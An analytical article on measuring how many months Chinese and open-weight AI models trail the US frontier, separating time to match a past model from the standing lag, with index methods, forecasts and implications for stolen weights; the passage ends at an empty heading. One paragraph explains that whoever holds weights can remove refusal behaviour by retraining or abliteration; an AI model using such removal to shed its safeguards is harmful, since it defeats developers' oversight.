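# Matching a past frontier AI model versus closing the gap to the moving frontier, and what each means for the value of stolen weights

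## What does it mean for one AI developer to be months behind another?

A handful of American companies, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build the most capable AI models. Other developers, many of them Chinese, build models that come close, and commentators usually measure the gap in months. In June 2026, a Chinese model called GLM-5.2 set off an argument over how many months the gap was. Some people wanted to know how far behind the Chinese developers were, and others wanted to know when those developers would match the abilities of a particular American model, but most treated these as the same question.

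### The dispute over GLM-5.2

Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu AI, released GLM-5.2 to its subscribers on 13 June and let anyone download it from 16 June. The company ranked it between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had launched in April and May. By that measure, Z.ai was about two months behind at most. But Anthropic had already built a stronger model, Claude Fable 5. It launched that model on 10 June and pulled it worldwide three days later because the US government had barred foreign nationals from using it, as Tom's Hardware reported in *CEO of Chinese Anthropic rival tells Elon Musk* (2026).

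David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar, made two remarks that month that seemed to conflict. He put the American lead at six to nine months, as Axios reported in *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*, and he called GLM-5.2 "as good as the currently available models from OpenAI and Anthropic", as Chen and Soni reported for Reuters. The remarks may be consistent, because Fable 5 was off the market when Sacks spoke, though The Next Web, in *A cheap Chinese AI model is closing in on Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), took them as a change of mind. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that benchmarks models, gave Fable 5 a score of 60 on its index, compared with 56 for Opus 4.8, the best model still on sale, and 51 for GLM-5.2. A developer can come close to the models its rivals are selling and still need most of a year to match the best model they have built.

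Others have predicted when China will match Fable 5. Elon Musk guessed that it would "probably" have a rival in the first quarter of 2027, and Z.ai's founder, Tang Jie, replied that it "won't take that long", in an exchange that Shen described in *Is China AI ready to match Anthropic's Fable 5?*. An X user who writes as Teortaxes based a prediction on the current gap, arguing that GLM-5.2 pointed to a gap of seven months, so China would have its own Fable by November or December. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2026) shared the post with the comment "Concerning." It is unclear where the seven months came from, since Teortaxes also put GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.7 or 4.8 in the same post, and Anthropic had released those models only that spring. Using the gap in June to predict a date in winter also assumes that the next match will take as long as the last one, and Teortaxes gave no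 reason to think so.

In *GLM-5.2 is the new best open model*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) accepted that one could call GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind, based on public release dates and excluding Fable 5 and its relatives. Mowshowitz treated matching Fable 5 as a separate question, and would have bet against Z.ai doing so by the end of 2026.

Even people who asked only how far behind GLM-5.2 was got different answers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing body, ran its own evaluations. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) puts the model's overall abilities on par with those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, then six months old, and its hacking skill on par with that of Claude Opus 4.6, then four months old. The newsletter Interconnects, in *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents*, judged GLM-5.2 to be as useful a coding assistant as Claude Opus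 4.5 and counted 204 days between the two models.

By November, Alibaba had launched Qwen4-Max, which it said beat Claude Fable 5.1 on coding benchmarks, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). So a Chinese developer had a Fable-class model, at least on coding, roughly when Teortaxes expected. But Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 six days before Alibaba's launch, according to *全球最强AI模型* (2026), a Chinese news report from IT之家, so the model Alibaba said it had beaten was no longer Anthropic's best.

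### Weights, and what it takes to run them

A model of this kind consists of a very large collection of numbers and a fairly short program that uses them. The program splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), then uses the numbers in a long series of multiplications and additions to compute a probability for each possible next token. It picks one, appends it to the text and starts again. The numbers begin as random values, and after each batch of training text, the training program adjusts them slightly to make the correct continuation more likely. The finished numbers are the model's weights. GLM-5.2 has 753 billion weights in a 1.51-terabyte download, or about two bytes per weight, according to Willison (2026), in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*. The whole model fits on a single hard disk.

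Producing such a file is expensive. According to RAND (2024), an American research organisation, it requires enormous computing power, training data, and accumulated improvements in training methods. For GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, RAND cited an estimate of thousands of years of processor time and a reported training cost of $78 million. The reported cost for Google's Gemini Ultra was nearly $200 million. Training runs have not become smaller since then. Z.ai reportedly trained GLM-5.2 on a cluster of about 100,000 Huawei chips.

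Running a finished model takes far less. The only requirements RAND names are the computing power to run it, which in 2024 cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, and the architecture, which is the plan by which the program arranges the numbers. Whoever has the weights may be able to work out the architecture from their structure. Mowshowitz mentions a user who ran a compressed copy of GLM-5.2 on six workstation graphics cards at about 30 tokens a second, which is enough for one person or a few. Someone who has the weights still needs a data centre to run thousands of copies at once.

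Whoever holds a model's weights also controls how the model is used. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access can read incoming requests, filter them and close accounts. It can also switch the model off, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. These safeguards don't apply to a copy run on someone else's machines, and the developer can't recall that copy. The copy will still refuse certain requests because it was trained to, but whoever holds the weights can remove this behavior through further training or through abliteration, a technique that finds the internal pattern behind the refusals and deletes it. CAISI therefore warns that users who host an open model themselves can get around its safeguards, however well the model resists trick prompts.

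Z.ai released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model, meaning anyone may download its weights, and its licence lets users modify it freely, so nobody needs to steal it. Theft matters only for closed models, whose developers keep the weights and offer only access to the model. Not all Chinese models are open-weight. Alibaba, for example, did not release the weights of Qwen4-Max.

The frontier is the highest capability that any developer has reached at a given date. The developer at the frontier is the leader, and a developer or group behind it is a follower. To measure how far behind a follower is, one has to say whether the frontier includes models that the public cannot use. Anthropic's staff had a model called Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, and Anthropic announced it on 7 April for selected organisations only. Fable 5, which Mowshowitz and others place in the same class, reached the public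 in June. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) used the April date, not knowing when other companies' models had first run internally. Counting from February instead of June puts a follower more than three months further behind, even when there is no disagreement about the models.

### Putting capability on one scale

A single benchmark, meaning a fixed set of scored test problems, is not enough to show that a follower has reached an earlier model's level. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, has become too easy to separate GLM-5.2 from Opus 4.8, which CAISI scored at 91.4 and 90.9 percent respectively. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which a model must rewrite a software tool in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7.

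The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which borrows from item response theory, developed by educational testers to compare students who had sat different exams. The method uses models' scores on 41 benchmarks, but many scores are missing because nobody has run every model on every test.

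Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes each benchmark by two numbers, a difficulty D and a slope α, and each model by one, its capability C. A formula ties them to the score one should expect:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

When a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, the exponent is zero and the expected score is 50 percent. More capable models have higher expected scores, and the slope determines how fast the score changes around that midpoint. Epoch AI gives the example of WeirdML and ARC-AGI, two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4 on the ECI scale. WeirdML has a slope of 0.08, so a model has to gain about 35 points of capability to go from 20 to 80 percent. ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21, so the same improvement in score takes only about 13 points. The steeper benchmark separates models sharply if their capability is near its difficulty, but barely distinguishes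 between the rest.

A statistical program estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, finding the values that best fit all the scores in the grid. This makes it possible to compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. If one model has been tested only on old benchmarks and another only on new ones, the scores of a third model tested on both show how much harder the new ones are. The program produces a range of plausible capability values for each model, and Epoch AI publishes the average with a 90 percent interval. A model is included only if it has at least four scores between 10 and 90 percent. Because all the values are estimated together, a model's value can shift a little when new results for other models are added.

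The scale's units are arbitrary. Adding ten to every capability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch AI therefore fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A score of 155 means nothing alone, but a five-point difference is meant to represent the same step anywhere on the scale. Release dates play no part in the fit, so the scale itself does not show how many months the leader took to climb from one score to another.

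A single score per model hides differences between skills. GLM-5.2, for example, was closer to the frontier in hacking than overall. Epoch AI also notes some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them to benchmarks more aggressively. If so, the index would make the followers look closer to the frontier than they are.

Artificial Analysis publishes a simpler index, a weighted average of test scores, which supplied many of the rankings in the June dispute. According to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the current version uses nine tests in four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general), and each category counts for a quarter of the total. The firm chooses the weights, giving 15 percent to FrontierCode, a programming test, and 5 percent to a test on long PDF documents.

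In a weighted average, a gain of ten percentage points on a given test counts the same whatever the starting score. Under the ECI formula, the capability needed for that gain depends on the starting score. With WeirdML's slope, a rise from 50 to 60 percent takes about 5 points of capability, and a rise from 88 to 98 percent takes about 24. Averages are also comparable only when the tests stay the same. When Artificial Analysis made its tests harder, Fable 5 went from 60 on version 4.1 to 50 on version 4.3, according to an Artificial Analysis post archived by The Code, so scores from June and the autumn cannot go on the same chart. Still, scaling01 finds that the average tracks users' experience well, and regards it as a measure of everyday usefulness more than of general capability.

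The estimated lag in months depends on which index is used. The argument from June resumed in July, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 and promised performance close to Fable 5's (Fortune, 2026). scaling01 put Kimi K3 about a month and a half behind the American frontier on the Artificial Analysis index and about five months behind on the ECI.

### Two questions about one gap

With a common scale, the two questions from June can be stated as two lengths of time. The matching time runs from the appearance of one of the leader's models until the follower first equals it. The trailing lag is how long ago the leader reached the level of the follower's best model today. scaling01 calls these the forward-looking and backward-looking gaps, and remarks that people who speak of "the gap" usually mean the backward-looking one, since the forward-looking gap for a current model is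 a forecast.

The time a follower takes to match a past model is easy to confuse with its distance behind the leader, because the two are equal on the day it catches up with that model. The 204 days that Interconnects counted from Opus 4.5 to GLM-5.2 can serve as either. That count doesn't show how long matching Fable 5 will take, and for that model the two measures may differ. Kimi K3 was about five months behind on the ECI, while scaling01 projected that Chinese developers would match Mythos Preview about nine to eleven months after its announcement.

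Stealing a model's weights lets a follower match that model sooner, but does not by itself close the gap to the leader's newer models. Suppose a follower steals the leader's best model in January and would otherwise have built an equal one by August. The theft gives it the use of that model seven months early. The stolen weights stay the same while the leader keeps training new models, and by August the leader may have released two better ones. How far behind those the follower is by then depends on what it did with the stolen model in the meantime.

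## How does the time to match a model differ from the standing distance behind the leader?

Let F(t) be the leader's capability at time t and G(t) the follower's, both in points on a common scale such as the ECI. The capability gap D is the difference between them on one date:

D(t) = F(t) − G(t)

The trailing lag L, which looks back to when the leader was at the follower's present level, solves

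F(t − L) = G(t)

The matching time M, which looks ahead to when the follower reaches the leader's present level, solves

G(t + M) = F(t)

On a chart with time along the bottom and capability up the side, D is the vertical distance between the two curves. L is the horizontal distance from the follower's latest point left to the leader's curve. M is the horizontal distance from the leader's latest point right to the follower's curve, which nobody can draw that far yet. The follower's standing distance is the gap that remains while both developers keep improving, and it can be stated as D in points or as L in months.

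As with the 204 days between Claude Opus 4.5 and GLM-5.2, a matching time turns into a trailing lag on the day of the match. In general,

L(t + M(t)) = M(t)

The proof is short. At time t + M the follower's level is G(t + M), which equals F(t) by the definition of M, and the leader was at F(t) exactly M months before. (This assumes that the leader keeps improving, so that it passes each level only once.)

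A trailing lag of five months is measured on an old model, which the leader had five months ago and the follower has just matched. How long the follower will take to match the leader's current model is still a forecast, because it depends on what the follower has yet to release.

The two also respond differently when the leader jumps ahead. If the leader launches a much stronger model tomorrow, D and M rise at once. L, the trailing lag, stays the same even if the launch doubles the leader's lead in points, because L depends only on when the leader passed the follower's current level, and a new release doesn't change that date.

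### Steady progress

Suppose the leader gains f points a month and the follower gains g. In the past L months the leader gained exactly the D points that now separate the two, so fL = D. In the next M months the follower has to gain those same D points, so gM = D. Therefore

L = D/f, M = D/g, and M/L = f/g

If the leader is improving faster than the follower, matching the leader's current model will take longer than the trailing lag suggests. For example, if a hypothetical leader is at 160 points and gains 1.25 a month, a follower at 154 that gains 1 a month has a trailing lag of 4.8 months but needs 6 months to reach 160.

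| | Today | In 6 months | In 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's level | 160 | 167.5 | 175 |
| Follower's level | 154 | 160 | 166 |
| Capability gap D (points) | 6 | 7.5 | 9 |
| Trailing lag L (months) | 4.8 | 6 | 7.2 |
| Matching time M (months) | 6 | 7.5 | 9 |

The follower reaches 160 after six months, so by the identity its trailing lag on that day is six months. It will eventually match every model the leader makes, but each match will take a little longer than the last. A model that the leader releases one month from now will take the follower six and a quarter months to match, instead of six.

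If the follower speeds up so that both gain 1.25 points a month, D stays at 6, and L and M both stay at 4.8 months. The follower matches every new model 4.8 months after its release but never gets any closer to the leader. A long record of matching the leader's models after the same delay is therefore no evidence that a follower is catching up. Evidence of that would have to include matching times that get shorter from one model to the next.

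Even a follower that is gaining on the leader may need far longer to catch it than to match its current model. If the original speeds are swapped, so that the leader gains 1 point a month and the follower 1.25, the follower matches today's model in 4.8 months. But the gap shrinks by only a quarter of a point a month, so closing the six points takes two years. In general, closing a gap of D points takes D/(g − f) months, which is very long when the speeds are close.

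Real speeds vary, but the formulas still hold if f is the leader's average speed over the past L months and g is the follower's average speed over the coming M months. The ratio M/L then depends on the leader's recent speed and the follower's future speed, which is one reason to be wary of estimating a matching time from a trailing lag.

The lag in months that a given point gap represents depends on how fast the leader is improving. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has gained 14 ECI points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering). Frontier models without such reasoning gained only 6 a year. A six-point gap is therefore a lag of about five months at the newer rate and a full year at the older one. Using a long-run rate can also give the wrong lag. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed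 models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) puts the best open-weight models an average of four months and eight points behind the closed frontier from January 2026. At 14 points a year, eight points would be nearly seven months. The leaders may have been gaining points unusually fast, though averages over several months need not match this calculation exactly.

### Releases come in steps

A developer's best public model stays the same for weeks or months until a better one replaces it, so both observed curves rise in steps rather than smoothly.

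The trailing lag, L, grows by a day every day until the follower's next release, even if nobody else releases anything. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used the Progress Index, a scale that Artificial Analysis publishes for comparisons over time. On that index, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3, was on par with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November and 93 days on 3 December, although neither model had changed. The lag also depends on which release is counted, since Moonshot had been selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro since 23 October, when the lag was 52 days.

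Because the leader's scores rise in steps, the follower's score also rarely equals any of them. Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026, scores between two OpenAI models on the ECI, GPT-5.3 Codex (5 February) and GPT-5.4 Pro (5 March). Its lag is 5.3 months counting from the weaker model's release and 4.4 months counting from the stronger one's. scaling01 reports both figures as the ends of a range.

The 5.3 months at one end of the range is the time Chinese developers took to match GPT-5.3 Codex, which Kimi K3 outscored. The 4.4 months at the other end is only the age of GPT-5.4 Pro, which Kimi K3 scored below and no Chinese developer had yet matched. Chinese developers still had not matched GPT-5.4 Pro in Epoch AI's table of 1 September, almost six months after the model's release.

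Published lags often use the stronger neighbour, the first proprietary model that equalled or beat the follower's score. Raschka and yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, both do this. When the scores nearly coincide, as GLM-5.2's and GPT-5.4's do on the Artificial Analysis index, the choice of neighbour makes little difference, so yaroslavvb's lag of 3.4 months for GLM-5.2 is also roughly a matching time. When the scores differ, using the stronger neighbour gives a shorter lag. yaroslavvb also warns that this method measures the gap at a given level of capability and leaves out how far ahead the best closed model is.

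The alternative is to fit a line through each side's best models and compare the lines. scaling01 prefers this because it treats both sides alike and shows whether the gap is growing. This method gives a trailing lag of 6.1 months at Kimi K3's release date, longer than either end of the bracket. The result depends on the kind of line, though, and a line through years of releases will hide a recent change of pace. scaling01 concedes that this could be unfair to Kimi K3, but doubts that the model broke the trend. scaling01 counts one or two changes in the trend in about five years, one with reasoning models in 2024 and arguably another with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and neither came from making models bigger, which is what Moonshot had done.

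GLM-5.1, which Z.ai released on 7 April 2026, shows how much the methods can differ. It scores 150.9 in Epoch AI's table, between OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro of October 2025 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro of November, which makes its lag 4.6 to 6.0 months by release dates. But Epoch AI's fitted line for the frontier passed 150.9 in late August, which makes the lag 7.3 months. No released model was on the line at that point, and GPT-5 Pro was two points below the line when it was released.

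A single model's score can also change the slope of a trend line. scaling01 estimates that Anthropic gains 25 ECI points a year if Mythos Preview is included and 18.1 if it isn't. Which side is improving faster can also depend on the index. On the Artificial Analysis index, scaling01's Chinese trend line is steeper than the American one and overtakes it in late 2027, but on the ECI the two never cross.

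When a match has already happened, adjacent models seem the better choice because they are real releases. A forecast has no later model to compare with, so it needs a trend line or some other assumption about how fast the follower improves.

### Kimi K3 and Claude Mythos Preview

Moonshot AI conceded in its launch announcement, *Kimi K3*, that the model still trailed Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in overall performance. scaling01 used the first benchmark results to compute an ECI of 155.5 for Kimi K3, which gave a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months.

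scaling01 then asked when Chinese developers would match Mythos Preview. Epoch AI had no score for that model, so scaling01 converted a figure from Anthropic's own version of the index and got 161, with a 90 percent interval from 158 to 166. The forecast is the date on which a fitted line reaches 161, counted from Anthropic's announcement on 7 April.

| Line fitted to | Reaches 161 | Matching time (months) | 90 percent interval (months) |
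|---|---|---|---|
| Best Chinese model at each date | 7 March 2027 | 11 | 8.7 to 14.4 |
| Moonshot AI's models | 23 December 2026 | 8.6 | 7.1 to 10.6 |
| Z.ai's models | 31 December 2026 | 8.8 | 6.6 to 12.5 |

These forecasts are consistent with the trailing lag of about five months because the two are measured from different models. The lag is the time from OpenAI's models of February and March to Kimi K3, while the forecasts start from Mythos, a stronger model that Anthropic announced in April. When Kimi K3 came out, 3.3 months had passed since that announcement, and Moonshot's line had another 5.3 months to go before matching Mythos.

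Comparing both quantities on the same day is fairer. On 7 April the best Chinese model was GLM-5.1, released that day, which had a trailing lag of 4.6 to 6.0 months measured by adjacent models. Mythos Preview scored about ten points higher. At Moonshot's fitted speed of 13.8 points a year, gaining ten points would take almost nine months, close to scaling01's forecast. The time to match (M) is therefore well above the standing lag (L) even when both are measured on the same day.

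This reflects how fast the leader moved in the preceding months, rather than a faster long-run pace among American developers. scaling01 puts OpenAI's long-run gain at 14.3 points a year, barely more than Moonshot's, and Z.ai's at 16.2. But the frontier rose almost eleven points in the six months between GPT-5 Pro in October and Mythos Preview in April, a rate of more than 20 a year. A follower that gains 14 points a year will take about nine months to cover the same distance. Mythos Preview also arrived ahead of trend, since Epoch AI's frontier line doesn't reach 161 until the middle of May.

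The 11 months for China and the 8.6 for Moonshot differ for another reason: the forecasts extend different histories. In July 2025 Moonshot's best model was about four points behind Alibaba's, and a year later it was the best in China, so Moonshot's trend line climbs faster than one drawn through the best Chinese model at each date. The two central forecasts can't both come true, because the best Chinese model is by definition at least as good as Moonshot's best. If Moonshot matches Mythos Preview in December, China has matched it in December. Fitting the data can't settle whether Moonshot's recent pace or the longer Chinese record is the better guide, and the gap of two and a half months between the answers is a reason to be cautious about forecasts of M.

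The intervals also leave out the uncertainty in Mythos Preview's score, which they hold fixed at 161. If the true score is 166, the top of scaling01's range, Moonshot would need more than four extra months at its fitted speed.

Trailing lags are also less certain than they look, even though they concern the past. The range of 4.4 to 5.3 months allows for the steps between OpenAI's releases but treats Kimi K3's score as exact. Epoch AI's later estimate for the model has a 90 percent interval from 154.7 to 159.7. Against the same table of frontier models, Kimi K3 would be more than seven months behind at the bottom of that interval and perhaps three or four at the top. This spread may overstate the uncertainty, since errors in the scores of neighbouring models can partly cancel, but the data are not precise enough to support a lag quoted to a tenth of a month.

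### Has a Chinese or open-weight model reached 161?

By 1 September 2026, none had. In Epoch AI's table for that date, only OpenAI and Anthropic have models at 161 or above. Kimi K3 is the best of the Chinese and open-weight models, at 157.3. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max, from August, is next among the Chinese models, at 156.4.

Kimi K3's score rose from 155.5 to 157.3 as more benchmark results came in, though the model itself hadn't changed. The target moved as well. Claude Fable 5, which scaling01 takes to be nearly as capable as Mythos Preview, went from 160 to 162.5 over the same period, so the gap between it and Kimi K3 grew from about four and a half points in July to just over five in September. That gap is substantial. According to Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, a five-point gain when the index launched roughly corresponded to a doubling of the METR time horizon, which is how long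 people need for the tasks that a model completes half the time.

The table predates Kimi K3.1 Pro, so it is still unclear whether that model matches a Mythos-class model on the ECI. Other indices suggest the match may have come early. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Artificial Analysis gave the new model 55 on its main index, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 53, and it is also above Fable 5 on the Progress Index. If it had a similar advantage on the ECI, Moonshot would have matched a Mythos-class model by 23 October, six and a half months after Anthropic's announcement. That is sooner than any of scaling01's central forecasts and slightly before the earliest date in the intervals.

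There is good reason not to assume the match was real, because Artificial Analysis's main index had already placed Kimi K3 much closer to the frontier than the ECI did. Even if it was, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 31 points behind Anthropic's newest model, Claude Fable 5.2, on the Progress Index (337 to 368) when Raschka compared the models on 3 December.

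## How large have the two quantities been since 2023?

Followers have matched many older models, though whether any has matched Mythos Preview is still unsettled. For the older models, the matching time can be measured rather than forecast. The release dates are mostly undisputed, but people disagree about what counts as a match, and a stricter test can add months to the matching time.

### Completed matches

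OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that an open-weight model first matched it about 14 months later. That model was DeepSeek-V2, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It scored 125 on the ECI and GPT-4 scored 126, but Epoch AI counted the two as equal because the difference was not statistically significant.

The gap between open and closed models disappeared two months later, in July 2024, when Meta released the weights of Llama 3.1 405B. Epoch AI rated it on par with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had launched 33 days earlier. The tie lasted seven weeks, until OpenAI released o1-mini. Because Meta is an American company, its release did not close the gap between China and the United States.

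In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) used a different test of equality. They divided the period since 2022 into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and chose separate benchmarks for each. They scaled the scores so that the best result of the era counted as 100, then averaged them into a composite. The table below combines their matches with those in Epoch AI's data. All the followers are open-weight models, and the third column gives matching times, measured from release to release.

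| Leader's model | Follower's match | Matching time (months) | Test of equality | Scores from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (14 March 2023) | DeepSeek-V2 (May 2024) | 14 | No significant difference on the ECI | Epoch AI |
| GPT-4o (13 May 2024) | DeepSeek-V3 (26 December 2024) | 7.5 | Composite of 94.1 against 95.5 | Cloutier and colleagues |
| o1-preview (12 September 2024) | DeepSeek-R1 update (28 May 2025) | 8.5 | Composite gap closed | Cloutier and colleagues |
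| o1 (17 December 2024) | DeepSeek-R1 update (28 May 2025) | 5.3 | Within one ECI point | Epoch AI |
| o3 (16 April 2025) | Kimi K2.5 (27 January 2026) | 9.4 | Higher ECI score | Epoch AI |
| GPT-5 (7 August 2025) | Kimi K2.6 (20 April 2026) | 8.4 | Higher ECI score | Epoch AI |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (24 November 2025) | Kimi K2.6 (20 April 2026) | 4.8 | Higher composite | Cloutier and colleagues |
| GPT-5.2 (11 December 2025) | GLM-5.2 (16 June 2026) | 6.1 | Higher composite | Cloutier and colleagues |

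Two of these matches have some independent support. CAISI also found GLM-5.2 similar to GPT-5.2 overall, and it found DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese model from April 2026, similar to GPT-5, again a lag of about eight months.

Small changes in the test for a match can shift its date substantially. DeepSeek-V3.2 came within a point of o3 on 1 December 2025, so allowing a one-point tolerance cuts the matching time for o3 from 9.4 months to 7.5. In Epoch AI's May 2026 table, GLM-5.1 fell 0.06 points short of GPT-5, so the first model to match GPT-5 was Kimi K2.6, thirteen days later. By September, after Epoch AI had added more results and re-estimated all the scores, GLM-5.1 was nearly a point ahead of GPT-5.

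Changing the index can matter more. On the ECI, GLM-5.1 narrowly passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.4 months, slightly sooner than Kimi K2.6 did on the SemiAnalysis composite. Interconnects, which judged the models by their usefulness as coding assistants, didn't find a match until GLM-5.2, after 6.7 months. The difference is larger for GPT-4o. Llama 3.1 405B was within half an ECI point of it after 71 days but scored only 86 on the composite, against GPT-4o's 95.5, so the match in the table came five months later.

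Kimi K3 outscored Claude Fable 5 on the composite about five weeks after Fable 5's launch, but it was still about five points behind on the ECI in September. Cloutier and colleagues don't fully trust their composite result. They say they still prefer Fable 5 for their daily work, partly because Anthropic has built better products around it and partly because developers can train their models on tasks that closely mimic public benchmarks.

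### Are matches coming sooner?

Cloutier and colleagues argue that the time open models take to catch up with an era's first closed model has halved with each new era. The fall from 8.5 months for o1-preview to 4.8 months for Opus 4.5 roughly fits this pattern.

But three eras give only three data points, and the result depends on which model starts each era. GPT-5.2 came out 17 days after Opus 4.5 and did better on the same benchmarks. Cloutier and colleagues start the era with Opus 4.5 because experts found it more reliable in use. That is a reasonable way to date an era, but it is odd to measure from that date to one set by a benchmark score. Starting with GPT-5.2 would give six months.

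On the ECI, with a one-point tolerance throughout, the matching times are 14 months for GPT-4, 5.3 for o1, 7.5 for o3 and 8.0 for GPT-5. They fell sharply after GPT-4 and then rose part of the way back, so they did not halve repeatedly.

Lists of completed matches also tend to make recent matching times look too short, because they leave out models that nobody has matched yet. Such a list includes GPT-5.3 Codex, which Kimi K3 overtook after 5.3 months, but omits GPT-5.4 Pro, which was still unmatched in September. The average will rise when a follower passes GPT-5.4 Pro.

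Even if matches really are coming sooner, leaders are also releasing models more often. By Cloutier and colleagues' count, the average interval between frontier releases fell from 213 days in the first era to 120 in the second and 51 in the third. At those rates, leaders would release about two more models in the 8.5 months it took to match o1-preview, and nearly three in the 4.8 months it took to match Opus 4.5. So the follower matched Opus 4.5 much faster, but at least as many newer models would have been released by then.

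All of these followers are companies with large computing clusters. Someone with a single consumer graphics card has to wait for a model small enough to run on it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that such models match frontier performance within a year.

### The standing distance

Epoch AI has published three estimates of the standing distance on the ECI, and it calculated each of them differently.

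The first, in October 2025, put open-weight models three months behind (3.5 before rounding, with a 90 percent interval from 1.1 to 5.3). For each capability level that both closed and open models had reached, Epoch AI measured the time between the first closed model and the first open model to reach it, then averaged those times over the levels. The three months are therefore an average matching time, although readers commonly take the figure as a lag. The average excluded levels that only the leaders had reached. Epoch AI averaged the capability gap over dates instead of levels and found it to be 7 points, with an interval from 0 to 14.

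In early 2026, Epoch AI found that Chinese models' trailing lag behind American models had averaged seven months since 2023, ranging from 4 to 14. For each day, Epoch AI took the best Chinese model and measured how long ago the leading American model had last scored no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. The longest lag, 14 months, was the time Chinese models took to match GPT-4. When Epoch AI published the analysis, no Chinese model had passed o3.

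Epoch AI says the Chinese gap closely resembles the gap between open and closed models, since nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight. Yet the Chinese gap is seven months, twice the 3.5-month gap for open models. Some of the difference comes from Meta, whose Llama models count as open but not as Chinese. The averaging method also matters, because a day-by-day average includes days when the lag grows only because the follower has released nothing new. The two figures also use different tests of equality, and it is unclear how much each factor contributes.

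The third estimate is the one from May 2026 that put open-weight models four months and eight ECI points behind. It is a true trailing lag, averaged over every day from 1 January to 28 May, but it uses a generous test for catching up. Epoch AI re-estimated the index many times, each time from a random resample of the benchmark scores. It counted an open model as having caught up with an older closed model if the open model scored higher in at least 5 percent of these runs, so a model that is probably weaker can pass.

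If the open model must have the higher score, the lag grows from four months to six. This explains most of the mismatch between the four-month lag and the eight-point gap, which would take the frontier nearly seven months to cover at its long-run pace. The capability gap doesn't depend on how a match is defined, because it is the difference between two scores on each day. Its 90 percent interval is fairly narrow, from 7 to 11 points.

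CAISI estimates longer lags. In May it estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best Chinese model it had tested, trailed the American frontier by about eight months, and that a lead of roughly that size was typical. CAISI (2026) used a method much like the ECI's, with 16 benchmarks and 35 models, and weighted five fields equally: hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 on its scale and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, a capability gap of 460 points. Each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time.

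Two months later CAISI put GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2, then six months old. China's apparent gain of two months on the United States between April and June may partly reflect a change in the test. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 include no test of abstract reasoning, one of the fields in which DeepSeek V4 Pro had done worst.

The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the trailing lag in cyber capabilities, meaning skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, at four to seven months in July 2026. The lag had been six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, then four months old, on 70 short tasks such as reverse engineering a program. On longer simulated attacks, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months old. The institute treats the second result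 as weaker evidence because it has far fewer simulations than short tasks.

Epoch AI's figure for cyber in October was at the upper end of that range. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that GLM-5.3, then the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index, scored where the closed frontier had been six to seven months earlier. This is also a trailing lag. Epoch AI found a similar lag of seven months in reasoning from photographs about how to assemble IKEA furniture, a task that has little in common with hacking.

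As of December 2026, the shortest current estimate of the trailing lag is three months, the gap between Kimi K3.1 Pro and the American frontier on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index at the start of the month. Most of the other 2026 estimates that require a real match, across general ability and cyber, fall between four and eight months, and about half a year seems the best guess. That could change when Epoch AI scores the autumn's Chinese models on the ECI. At the end of November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned of a lag of up to nine months, citing American export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). The upper end of that forecast is only a month longer than CAISI's estimate from the spring.

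All of these lags date from a period when American developers were moving as fast as they could. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, point out that Chinese capabilities come partly from American ones, through distillation and other routes. They add that policymakers who want to slow American developers need to know how large the gap would be after a slowdown, which today's lag does not measure.

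### Why estimates for the same model differ

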